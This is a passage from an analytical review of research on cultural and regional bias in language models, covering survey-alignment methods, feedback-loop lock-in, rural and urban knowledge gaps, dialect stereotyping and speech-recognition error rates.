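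Indian participants took 53% of their text from the suggestions, compared with 42% for Americans, and this heavier reliance may account for some of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues regard it as part of the problem rather than a flaw in the experiment. That is reasonable if the question is what happens when people use the tool, but the difference in reliance makes it harder to tell how much of the effect comes from the model's Western bias.

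Some of the changes resemble cultural simplification. In the paper's examples, an Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one who had suggestions wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". There is weaker evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about. The share of Indians who wrote about an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, but the groups were too small to conclude much from the difference.

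The experiment shows that suggestions can shift what people write while the suggestions are on the screen, but it did not test whether anyone's style stayed different afterwards. Of the Indian participants, 85% had a degree, and all of them used a platform that operates in English, so the result may not hold for people in villages or for writing in Hindi or Tamil. Agarwal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people's opinions moved towards those of an opinionated model they wrote with.

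### What changes over time

The best evidence that language models have an effect beyond on-screen text comes from speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, keeping only unscripted conversation. They compared the use of each word that ChatGPT favours with that of a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than this comparison predicted.

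An experiment with 496 people suggests how such words spread. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

But the use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts, as people came to recognise it as a chatbot's word and OpenAI made a newer model free. The use of other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed high. People can evidently pick up a model's habits and later drop them. These are changes in vocabulary, and saying "delve" does not mean that someone has adopted a Western or urban outlook.

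Models' text is already entering the written record, which is the other half of the loop. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reviews research estimating that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024, and that models had modified 22% of the content of computer science papers by September of that year. The 20% in the earlier calculation is therefore realistic for some kinds of text, though not necessarily for the web as a whole.

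Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, tried to model and measure the whole loop. In their mathematical model, users estimate some unknown quantity from their own observations and also consult one AI system, which learns from what the users believe. The users treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, and so they count the same evidence twice. If λ₁ is the weight that the system gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the system's, the group ends up confident of something false whenever

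number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Below it, the group finds the truth. The result depends on users not realising that the system is echoing them, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge counteract this effect. The model also concerns quantities that have a true value, which a custom or a moral outlook may not have. It does not favour the views of a dominant group over anyone else's mistakes.

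Qiu and colleagues analysed nearly 838,000 real conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT, measuring the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Over about a year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards after each of three model version changes, as expected from a feedback loop. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and cannot rule out other causes.

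Even if diversity fell, that would not show whose views were gaining ground. These studies therefore do not establish that society's viewpoints will change lastingly, though the prediction remains plausible. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised trials, run either by AI companies or through a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. To test the claim about hegemony, such a trial would also have to record which views people moved towards and whether they still held them after they stopped using the chatbot.

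## Cultural alignment: comparing model answers with surveys

Researchers compare a model's answers with international surveys to measure its cultural alignment, the degree to which the answers match the values, norms or knowledge of a given group. If narrow evaluation pulls models towards dominant viewpoints, their answers should be closer to those of some populations than others. Training data alone could produce the same pattern, so finding it would not show that raters caused it.

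### One question, step by step

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) set out a procedure that later studies have adapted. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer. They then calculated the share of each country's respondents who had chosen each answer, measured how far the model's probabilities were from those shares, and averaged the differences over all the questions. Researchers who can't see a model's probabilities instead ask it each question many times and count its replies.

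One of the questions is whether employers should favour a country's own people over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Suppose a researcher asks a model this question 100 times and compares the replies with survey results from two countries. The numbers are invented, and the table merges the original answer options into three.

| Answer | Model | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 20% | 30% | 70% |
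| Neither | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Disagree | 60% | 50% | 20% |

The simplest distance is half the sum of the gaps, which equals the share of the model's replies that would have to change for the two columns to match:

Country A: (10 + 0 + 10) / 2 = 10 points

Country B: (50 + 10 + 40) / 2 = 50 points

Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sides have no answer in common. If p is the model's share for an answer, q is the country's share and m is the average of the two, then

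distance = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

where Σ means adding up over all the answers. This gives 0.10 for country A and 0.44 for country B, so the model is closer to country A on this question.

Neither measure accounts for the order of the answers. If everyone in a country chose "disagree strongly" and the model always chose "disagree", the Jensen–Shannon distance would be 1, the same as if the model always chose "agree strongly". Some researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move to match. But similarity scores based on it can be high even when the match is poor. If people split 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% over four answers, a model that picked answers at random would score 0.90 out of 1.

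### Who answered the survey

The World Values Survey reaches a much wider range of people than online panels do. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that its samples represent all adults living in private households. Interviewers mostly question people face to face at home, though they also use post, telephone and the internet, so people can take part even if they cannot read, do not go online or live far from a university. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. After cleaning the data, Atari and colleagues had answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries, an average of about 1,450 per country.

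According to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), the questionnaire has 259 questions, which interviewers ask in each country's national language or main regional languages. People who speak only a small minority language may be unable to answer. About two-thirds of the world's countries did not take part in this wave, so the survey can't show how closely a model's answers match those of people there. The survey answers are now four to nine years old, so some of the difference between a 2026 model's answers and a country's may come from changes in the country.

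### The first comparisons

Durmus and colleagues tested one chatbot model from their employer, Anthropic. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries, but they were often more one-sided. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians surveyed chose the economy.

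The people whose feedback had trained this model were mostly North Americans, but Durmus and colleagues found, to their surprise, that varying the amount of feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. Although they report this check only briefly and for a single model, it is one of the few direct tests of how much raters contribute to a model's national leaning, and it is evidence against a large contribution.

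Atari and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's GPT models each of the survey's questions 1,000 times. Its answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany, and farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 countries for which they had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the more distant a country was, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70).

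The resemblance was at least as strongly related to a country's income per head and its score on the UN's Human Development Index (0.85 for each). The result therefore can't separate being Western from being rich, two traits that differ, as Uruguay's high position illustrates. On some underlying dimensions of the survey, the model was unlike any of the human populations, so its answers weren't necessarily typical of Americans even though they were the closest match.

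In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of five GPT models with survey answers from 107 countries and territories. They used ten questions that political scientists combine into a two-dimensional map of the world's values. One dimension runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. On this map, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied on the traditional-secular dimension, with GPT-4-turbo more traditional than the others.

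Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can replace its bias towards the West with an exaggerated version of that country's views. When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer as an average person from each country, its average distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Durmus and colleagues used a question about sex between unmarried adults, which about 31% of Russians called morally unacceptable. The model they tested almost never gave that answer by default, but when asked to answer as a Russian, it gave it a probability of 74%.

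### Newer models

In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) compared five models' answers with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, with a particular focus on religion. They conclude that the models match public opinion well on general social questions but consistently misrepresent religious views. GPT-4o-mini's similarity score, based on the Wasserstein distance, was 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%.

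The evidence that models do especially badly on religious questions is mixed. On the two other measures that Shankar and colleagues used, religious and other questions differed by less than 0.02, and Gemini's answers were slightly closer to the survey responses on the religious ones. Even on the first measure, GPT-4o-mini did worse on demographic topics such as age and income than on religion. Random answers can also sometimes score around 90%, so a score at that level doesn't by itself show close alignment.

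Depending on the questions and the measure, the same model can appear to do very well or very badly. Shankar and colleagues list a small version of Llama 3.2 with a similarity score of 0.95 for Taiwan, but also a Jensen–Shannon figure of 0.88, which is close to the worst possible. Both figures can't describe the same five-option questions, because a divergence that large would limit the similarity score to about 0.8. The first figure probably covers non-religious questions and the second religious ones. If so, the model did very badly on the religious questions for Taiwan, and the score of 0.95 doesn't reflect that.

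A separate test supports their concern more directly. GPT-4o-mini was given a positive and a negative scenario about an Indian religious community and had to choose the more plausible one. It tended to choose the negative scenarios for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, and the positive ones for Hindus, Sikhs and Sufis. Sikhs are also a minority, so the split was not simply between the Hindu majority and everyone else.

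People don't usually ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires, so Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested the advice they give. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten invented personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or give up a job at a husband's request. Jeripity Venkata presented the dilemmas as if they came from users in ten countries, in English or the local language, sometimes with a sentence naming the user's country. Two other language models scored each of the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country's own values, taken from a related question in the World Values Survey.

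On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85), followed by India (+0.82). For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey scores (−0.43), and Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models hold an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society. By topic, the gap was largest for women's careers after marriage. The models were slightly more deferential than the survey scores on whether to challenge a manager's bad decision.

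These gaps depend on how the audit converted survey answers to the 1–5 scale, and the conversion looks wrong. On attitudes to divorce, Nigeria scores exactly 1.00 and Japan exactly 5.00. Jeripity Venkata describes such values as national averages at the ends of the original answer scale, but a country could only average that if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. More likely, the audit rescaled the answers so that the lowest country got 1 and the highest got 5. The scores would then show how a country compares with the others, and subtracting them from a score for advice would make little sense. Japan scores 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so on those no advice could score as more individualist than the Japanese.

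The advice scores alone are more informative. They averaged about 4.2 for American users, 3.9 for Nigerians, 3.7 for Japanese and 3.0 for Indians. The models adapted their advice to the country, and for every country except India it was clearly on the individualist side of the midpoint. But the scoring models' input included each imaginary user's country, which may have influenced the scores, and no human checked them. The dilemmas may also favour individualist advice. In one, a doctor has recommended therapy to someone who has been anxious for almost a year, and the family objects out of shame. Many people in Lagos or Delhi would also recommend therapy.

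How the language of a prompt affects a model's answers remains unclear. When the country was stated, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was slightly more individualist, and GPT-5.4's showed no significant difference. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, found that no language leaned the same way on all 14 topics, and that any tendency of the 16 languages to group by civilisation could not be distinguished from chance. *Multilingual != Multicultural*, by Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, compared models with the World Values Survey in four languages. According to *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of over 50 papers, it found that a model's skill in several languages doesn't reliably predict its cultural alignment.

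### How far to trust the distances

Rewording or reformatting a survey question can change a model's answer even if the meaning stays the same. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 survey questions to five leading models and varied only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answer options or having the model reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, such changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. Changing the presentation could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about which country a model resembles.

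Leaving out a neutral answer can also create an apparent bias. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found uneven preferences when they offered no neutral answer, but GPT-4o chose the neutral answer every time once they added it.

Unstable answers do not explain why the errors so often point in the same direction. Tao and colleagues averaged answers over ten wordings for four of their five models, and all five models still leaned towards self-expression values, whereas random errors would have scattered them across the map. But all ten wordings were in English and varied only the description of the respondent, so the averaging does not rule out a consistent effect of language or format. Khan and colleagues do not regard such evaluations as fundamentally invalid,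 but they recommend that researchers commit to a method before seeing the results and that others try to disprove the findings.

A model's answers can also match a country's by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers on behalf of different countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale. Countries whose people hold views near the middle then look well represented, even if the model has no information about them. The study therefore also considered how far a model's answers for a country departed from the global average.

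Survey answers may not be comparable between countries, because people use rating scales differently. Suppose people in two countries care equally about living in a democracy, but those in one country avoid the ends of a ten-point scale. Their average might be 7 and the other country's 8.5. A model that answered 9 would look closer to the second country, although both populations hold the same view. But differences in scale use are unlikely to explain the largest gaps between countries, such as whether most people think a husband may beat his wife.

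Using a survey designed for people on a language model is harder to justify. Someone who tells an interviewer that religion is very important probably behaves accordingly. Tao and colleagues cite evidence that people's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with what they do, but warn against assuming the same of a model. *Faithful or evasive?* relays a similar warning against applying human scales to AI without first showing that they measure the same thing in both. Tests of advice avoid some of this problem, but somebody has to score the advice.

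National averages represent culture poorly. If half of a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, a model that always answers "neither" matches the average exactly, even though no respondent gave that answer. Comparing the full spread of answers prevents this error but still treats the country as a single unit. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that opinions vary widely within countries and call their averages a simplifying assumption. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) instead examines how far respondents share a set of answers, comparing countries with low and high ethnic diversity. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) looks at social differences among Europeans.

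Oh and colleagues object to the format as well as the averages. In their view, most evaluations reduce culture to trivia or fixed values and test it with isolated questions. Much of culture is how people deal with each other, such as opening an email to a superior in Korea with a remark about the season, so a model could match every Korean survey average and still write a rude email. Bagheri Nezhad says such proxies capture only part of culture and cites research in which open-ended and multiple-choice tests led to different conclusions.

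This objection limits what a survey comparison can show, but surveys are still worth using. An open-ended test needs people to judge the answers, and recruiting a representative sample of judges in 60 countries would be extremely expensive. The World Values Survey has already recruited its respondents, including many whom online panels would miss. Its questions also address divorce, obedience and trust in strangers rather than trivia.

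We can therefore have little confidence in the exact distances or in rankings of countries with close scores. The broad pattern is better supported, because several teams using different questions and measures found that models from 2023 and 2024 answered most like people in rich, mostly Western countries. There is less evidence about models from 2026, and the audit of advice has serious flaws.

### Whether closer is better

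Much of this research treats a model's distance from a country's views as a fault to correct. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* questions this by examining whether less Western models are also more likely to express views that conflict with human rights. The researchers put questions from the World Values Survey to five models and ranked countries by how closely each model's answers matched those of the country's people. They then correlated this ranking with each WEIRD trait, as the conference audits had done for research samples.

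Three language models checked every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional declarations from South-East Asia, the Arab world and Africa. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three flagged a conflict with an article. The table gives each tested model's correlation with the "Western" trait and the share of its answers that counted as violations.

| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Universal Declaration | South-East Asian | Arab | African |
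|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

The researchers conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, and that improving cultural representation therefore carries a risk. Their figures give this conclusion little support, because the difference of two to four percentage points appears only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was the most Western of the five models, but its violation rate was almost the same as Qwen's under the Universal Declaration and higher than BLOOM's under all three regional documents. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 gave fewer objectionable answers than the others, for reasons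 that may have nothing to do with being Western.

The count of violations is also questionable. In a manual check of 150 answers, the scoring models were right 91% of the time, so their errors could easily exceed the differences between the models being tested. The scoring models also counted some descriptions of politics as violations. When GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, they scored this as a breach of political rights, although the answer doesn't endorse the practice.

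The conflict still arises on some questions. On whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never justified", as did 91% of respondents in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan. To match Tajik opinion more closely, the model's answers would have to oppose wife-beating less firmly. If that would make the model worse, then a shorter distance between its answers and a country's survey responses is not always an improvement.

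Pluralists hold that reasonable people can live by different values and that no single ranking of those values is correct. Most disagreements between cultures don't involve anyone's basic rights. One dilemma in the 2026 audit concerns an eldest child who has a good job offer abroad and ageing parents who need help at home. A person in that position can choose to stay without being oppressed or confused, and a chatbot that always recommended the job would impose one outlook. Oh and colleagues worry about models converging on a single dominant viewpoint, but add that taking cultural differences seriously does not mean accepting every norm uncritically.

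Defenders of universal rights reply that a majority's approval cannot make a beating acceptable. They can also argue that these rights are not merely a Western taste, since the regional documents share the Universal Declaration's commitment to dignity and equality. Pluralists can respond that much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the Declaration in 1948, and that the African Charter gives more weight to collective rights. The boundaries of human rights are also uncertain, and the researchers who checked the violations by hand disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours is a breach or a personal preference. Such doubts justify caution about borderline cases, but domestic violence is hardly a borderline case.

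Both positions can make a country seem more united than it is. In Tajikistan, nearly a quarter of respondents said that wife-beating is never justified, and a model that adopted the majority's answer would contradict them. The person asking for advice may well be a dissenter, since a woman who is content to leave her job has less reason to ask a chatbot whether she must. But outsiders can misuse this argument by listening only to the local people who already agree with them. A woman who asks about an arranged marriage may want to know how to refuse, or how to accept without losing her independence. The chatbot can't tell which from national statistics, so it would do better to ask her.

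The right answer also depends on whether the user wants a description or advice. If a user asks what people in Tajikistan think about wife-beating, an accurate reply would report the survey results, including the minority view. If a man asks whether he may beat his wife, a model that copied the spread of survey answers would fail to say "never" to about three men in four, which would be absurd. Survey comparisons are a reasonable test of how well a model describes a population, but a much worse guide to what it should recommend.

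None of this is a reason to exclude people from an evaluation because of the views they might hold. Including a group means collecting its judgments, reporting them and taking account of the reasons behind them, but the model need not endorse them. Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to leave her violent husband at once, and many rural raters give the answer a low rating. Some may believe that a wife should obey, and the developer can record that view and overrule it. Others may know that the nearest shelter is a day's journey away and that leaving without money or a plan is dangerous. If the developer had excluded rural raters to avoid the view that wives should obey, it would also have missed this safety problem, and the chatbot would keep giving dangerous advice.

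A developer could abuse this distinction by consulting rural raters and then overruling them every time. It would help if developers stated in advance the grounds for overruling a judgment, such as a conflict with basic rights, and applied the same grounds to graduates in the capital. Graduates' views can also conflict with those rights, but developers who treat these views as the neutral default are less likely to question them.

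## Differences within countries: rural residence, education and income

Comparing a model with whole countries can't show whether it suits farmers as well as it suits office workers in the capital. Critics of urban samples generally expect it to suit farmers less well, but that may depend on what we measure. A model could give answers close to a farmer's values, yet contain little information about the nearest town and produce wrong judgments about anyone who writes in the local dialect. Researchers have studied values, places and speech separately, and only some of the results match what the critics expect.

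### Values

The best evidence on values comes from *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, in which Wightman, Bied and De Bie compared ten models with the 50,116 respondents of the European Social Survey. The survey ran in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel, and it aims to cover everyone aged 15 or over who lives in a private household. The researchers put 47 of its questions about values and opinions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked each question 20 times in English and kept each model's most common answer, then dropped eight questions that not all the models had answered. For each respondent and question, they calculated

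alignment = 1 − (steps between the two answers) / (number of answer options)

If a respondent chose "agree" on a five-point scale and the model chose "disagree", the answers are two steps apart and the score is 0.6. The models' average scores across all questions and respondents ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. The two highest scorers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model, tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never far from anyone's answer. The researchers therefore compared each group's score with the average for all respondents and averaged the difference across the ten models.

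Of the 15 social traits examined, those linked to class showed the most consistent pattern. Alignment rose with education, income and occupational status. It was also higher for people who were less religious or more interested in politics. The table compares some of the gaps.

| Groups compared | Gap in alignment |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria, the highest and lowest countries | 0.0896 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
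| People who felt most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.0385 |
| People on farms or in the countryside and all respondents | 0.0145 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 |

The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, wider than the gap between any two groups defined by a single trait.

Among the residence groups, people on farms or in the countryside had the highest alignment with the models, and people in the suburbs scored higher than people in big cities. The rural group's lead over the average respondent is small, about 0.07 of a step on a five-point question, but critics would predict the opposite. If models had absorbed the outlook of city people, their answers should be furthest from the views of people who live furthest from cities. In Europe, class and religion appear to matter more than residence.

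The countryside figure pools all 30 countries without adjusting for nationality or schooling, so it may partly reflect which European countries countryside residents live in. In a hypothetical example, 15% of respondents in a high-scoring country live in the countryside, but only 3% in a low-scoring one. The countries' scores differ by 0.09, and in both countries, countryside residents score 0.01 lower than their compatriots. If the samples are equally large, countryside residents will still score about 0.02 higher in the pooled data, because most of them live in the high-scoring country.

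Wightman and colleagues made the reverse adjustment, reweighting each country's respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of social traits. The differences between countries hardly shrank. Depending on the model, nationality alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, about as much as all 15 traits together or more. Nationality and the traits combined explained between 28% and 43%. But for most models, nationality explained much less of the variation on 21 questions about personal values, such as how much respondents resemble a person with a given outlook. The full set also covers topics such as gay rights and European unification, on which national politics and media may have more influence.

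The countryside result may not carry over to Africa, Asia or Latin America. People in the European countryside may be retired teachers or commuting lawyers, and nearly all of them can read the national language. In countries where rural people are much poorer and have spent far less time at school than city people, we would expect models' values to align less with those of rural people, based on the European pattern for class. Wightman and colleagues call for similar work with Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, the main opinion surveys of Africa and Latin America, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparison of models' values with those of rural and urban people in any of the three regions.

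The nearest substitute is research on imitation, in which a model predicts how a given group would answer. *SimBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets, including Afrobarometer. On its scale, a baseline that gives every answer the same probability scores 0, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, scored about 41. When the researchers specified where people lived, instead of asking about the general population, scores fell by 3.2 points on average. They fell by 4.5 points for income, 2.6 for education and 9.9 for religious practice. The researchers had picked the questions on which groups differed most, so these drops are probably upper limits. The drop for residence also combines urban and rural groups, so it doesn't show that models imitate rural people worse than urban people.

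*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tested how accurately GPT-4o could predict individual Americans' survey answers from each of five kinds of information about them. Its predictions were always least accurate for rural people and most accurate for suburban people, but the gap was only 1 to 3 percentage points. A model that can predict rural people's answers from such information may still give quite different answers by default, when it isn't given any.

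### Places

Models' knowledge of places fits the critics' expectation better. In *Big City Bias*, Campanella and van der Goot (2024) asked five models to estimate salaries, particular employers' local headcounts, and driving times in 384 American metropolitan areas. All five models are now obsolete, but the study was an early attempt to measure the effect of a city's size. Errors tended to be larger for smaller cities on every task and for every model. The table gives the average errors of GPT-4, the most capable of the five.

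| Task | Error in the 10 largest areas | Error in the 10 smallest areas |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 13% | 23% |
| Local staff of an employer | 69% | 244% |
| Driving times | 57% | 233% |

Percentage errors exaggerate part of this difference. Being wrong by 300 staff is an error of 3% for an employer of 10,000 people and 300% for an employer of 100. Salaries don't shrink with city size in the same way, so the rise in salary error from 13% to 23% is better evidence. Even for salaries, population accounted for only 17% of the variation in GPT-4's errors, which was the strongest relationship in the study.

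The usual explanation is that people have written less about small places. Campanella and van der Goot illustrate this with Wikipedia searches, which returned 114,067 results for New York and 1,516 for Eagle Pass in Texas, the smallest of the 384 areas. But New York has over 300 times as many residents and only 75 times as many results, so Eagle Pass has about four times as many results per resident. Its total may still be too little for a model to learn from, so giving each place text in proportion to its population would not make models equally accurate about every place.

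All the places in *Big City Bias* are metropolitan areas, so it provides no evidence about rural areas. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) does cover rural areas, testing models on over 12,000 questions drawn from census data, local news and social media. On questions from the news, models did much better on urban areas, and their answers about rural areas had less depth. On questions from social media, models did worse on urban areas, an "urban penalty" that the researchers attribute to the slang and complicated conversations of densely populated places. They describe the problem for rural areas as a "poverty of data" and the one for well-documented cities as a "poverty of precision".

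The rural disadvantage therefore depends on the kind of knowledge a test covers. Part of the reversal may occur because the city questions are harder. For example, a thread in a big city's forum might be about one of 200 bakeries, while a thread in a small town's forum might be about the only one.

The same two researchers had already built a similar test, *LocalBench*, with Yifei Xu (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), and the way they built it shows why rural places are hard to test. *LocalBench* contains 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. A language model wrote some of them from local news articles and Reddit threads, and others came straight from official statistics, such as a county's median household income or the share of its cropland that farmers fertilise. The best of 13 models answered 57% of the non-numerical questions correctly. No model got more than 15.5% of the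 numerical questions right, where an answer had to be within 2% of the true figure. Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the non-numerical questions from 52.5% to 56.8% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%. The models did poorly on American counties in general, including urban ones.

The test could include a county only if it had a local news outlet, an active forum or complete statistics. For the statistical questions, Gao and colleagues chose from the 681 counties with data on all 34 indicators, out of more than 3,100 in the country. The least documented counties, where models would probably do worst, were the most likely to be excluded. They acknowledge that rural counties with little online presence remain under-represented. Tests built this way probably underestimate any urban advantage.

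AI-generated pictures of small places can also be generic. Junghwan Kim and colleagues had an image generator depict Washington, D.C., the Virginia cities of Richmond and Virginia Beach, and the Virginia town of Blacksburg. Virginia Tech reports that 129 survey participants rated the pictures for realism and for how well they captured each place, and gave higher ratings to pictures of the larger places. The pictures of Blacksburg left out Hokie Stone, the local stone on the university's buildings. Long-term residents were more critical than newcomers, so a panel of outsiders might have missed some faults.

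The study appeared in 2026 but used DALL·E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, and image generators have improved greatly since then. Blacksburg is also a university town rather than a village, and a comparison of four places can't separate the effect of a place's size from that of its fame. The finding is plausible for its time but is weak evidence about current systems or the countryside.

### Dialects and speech recognition

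People's writing can reveal where they come from even if they don't mention it. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, and Germans have long associated dialects with peasants and the countryside. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models make the same association. They took 50 Wikipedia texts in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, and paired each text with a standard German version that had the same content.

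In one task, the model saw both versions as samples from two writers and had to assign adjectives such as "scholarly", "illiterate" or "agricultural" to one writer or the other. In another, it wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a decision about them, such as which should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker, or which should buy a home near open fields and which among skyscrapers. The researchers scored the decisions from −1 to 1:

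bias = share of decisions that fit the stereotype − share that go against it

Given only the texts, GPT-5 Mini linked dialect with rural life in 89% of its decisions (a score of 0.78) and with less education in about 95% (0.91). Replacing the texts with a statement that one writer used a dialect usually made the bias stronger, and Qwen 2.5 72B then scored 0.89 for rural life. Larger models generally showed more bias than smaller ones from the same family.

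The models' treatment of German dialect was more than a reaction to apparent mistakes. Bui and colleagues tested this by randomly altering about half the words in the standard German texts, changing letters or adding, removing or swapping words. The models also linked the altered texts with rural life and carelessness, but significantly less strongly than they did the dialect texts.

Dialect speakers are more concentrated outside cities, so linking a dialect with the countryside is not unreasonable. Steering someone towards farm work because they write in dialect is much harder to defend, especially when the other writer has expressed exactly the same thoughts. But the forced choice between two writers probably makes the bias look larger than it would be in ordinary use. A slight leaning can produce a score near 1 if it tips every decision the same way, and a chatbot rarely has to choose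 which of two users should do farm work. People also speak German dialects far more than they write them, so a Wikipedia article in Bavarian is an unusual sample of how Bavarians use language.

For people who mainly speak their dialect, speech recognition may matter more. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

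The largest recent test that includes many rural speakers is *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which ran 14 speech recognition systems on 536 hours of telephone conversation from 36,691 people in India, in 15 languages. The test accepted several spellings of a word where Indians use more than one. Average error rates ranged from about 4% in one district to 44% in another, and tended to be lower in metropolitan districts.

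Language explains much of the variation between districts, so this difference may not reflect an urban advantage alone. The system with the lowest error rates in most languages had a rate of 5% for Hindi, but 21% for Bhojpuri and 25% for Maithili, two languages of northern and eastern India that have had less attention from developers. District rates were below 10% in much of the Hindi-speaking north, which includes many villages. Differences by income were small, and richer speakers had slightly higher error rates, possibly because they mix more English into their speech. Moving away from home could matter far more than wealth. Error rates reached 55% to 65% for speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India, who were living in Tamil Nadu in the far south.

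*Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a second Indian test, looked at area and schooling more directly. Field teams recorded 5,099 people from 356 districts, covering all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. The error rate of IndicConformer, an open Indian model and the most accurate of the ten systems tested, varied by less than 2 percentage points across age, gender and area, which appears to mean rural or urban. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made more errors overall, and its error rate was over 5 points higher for people with no schooling than for graduates. The other systems showed little sign of this gap, so it isn't an unavoidable result of how people with little schooling speak.

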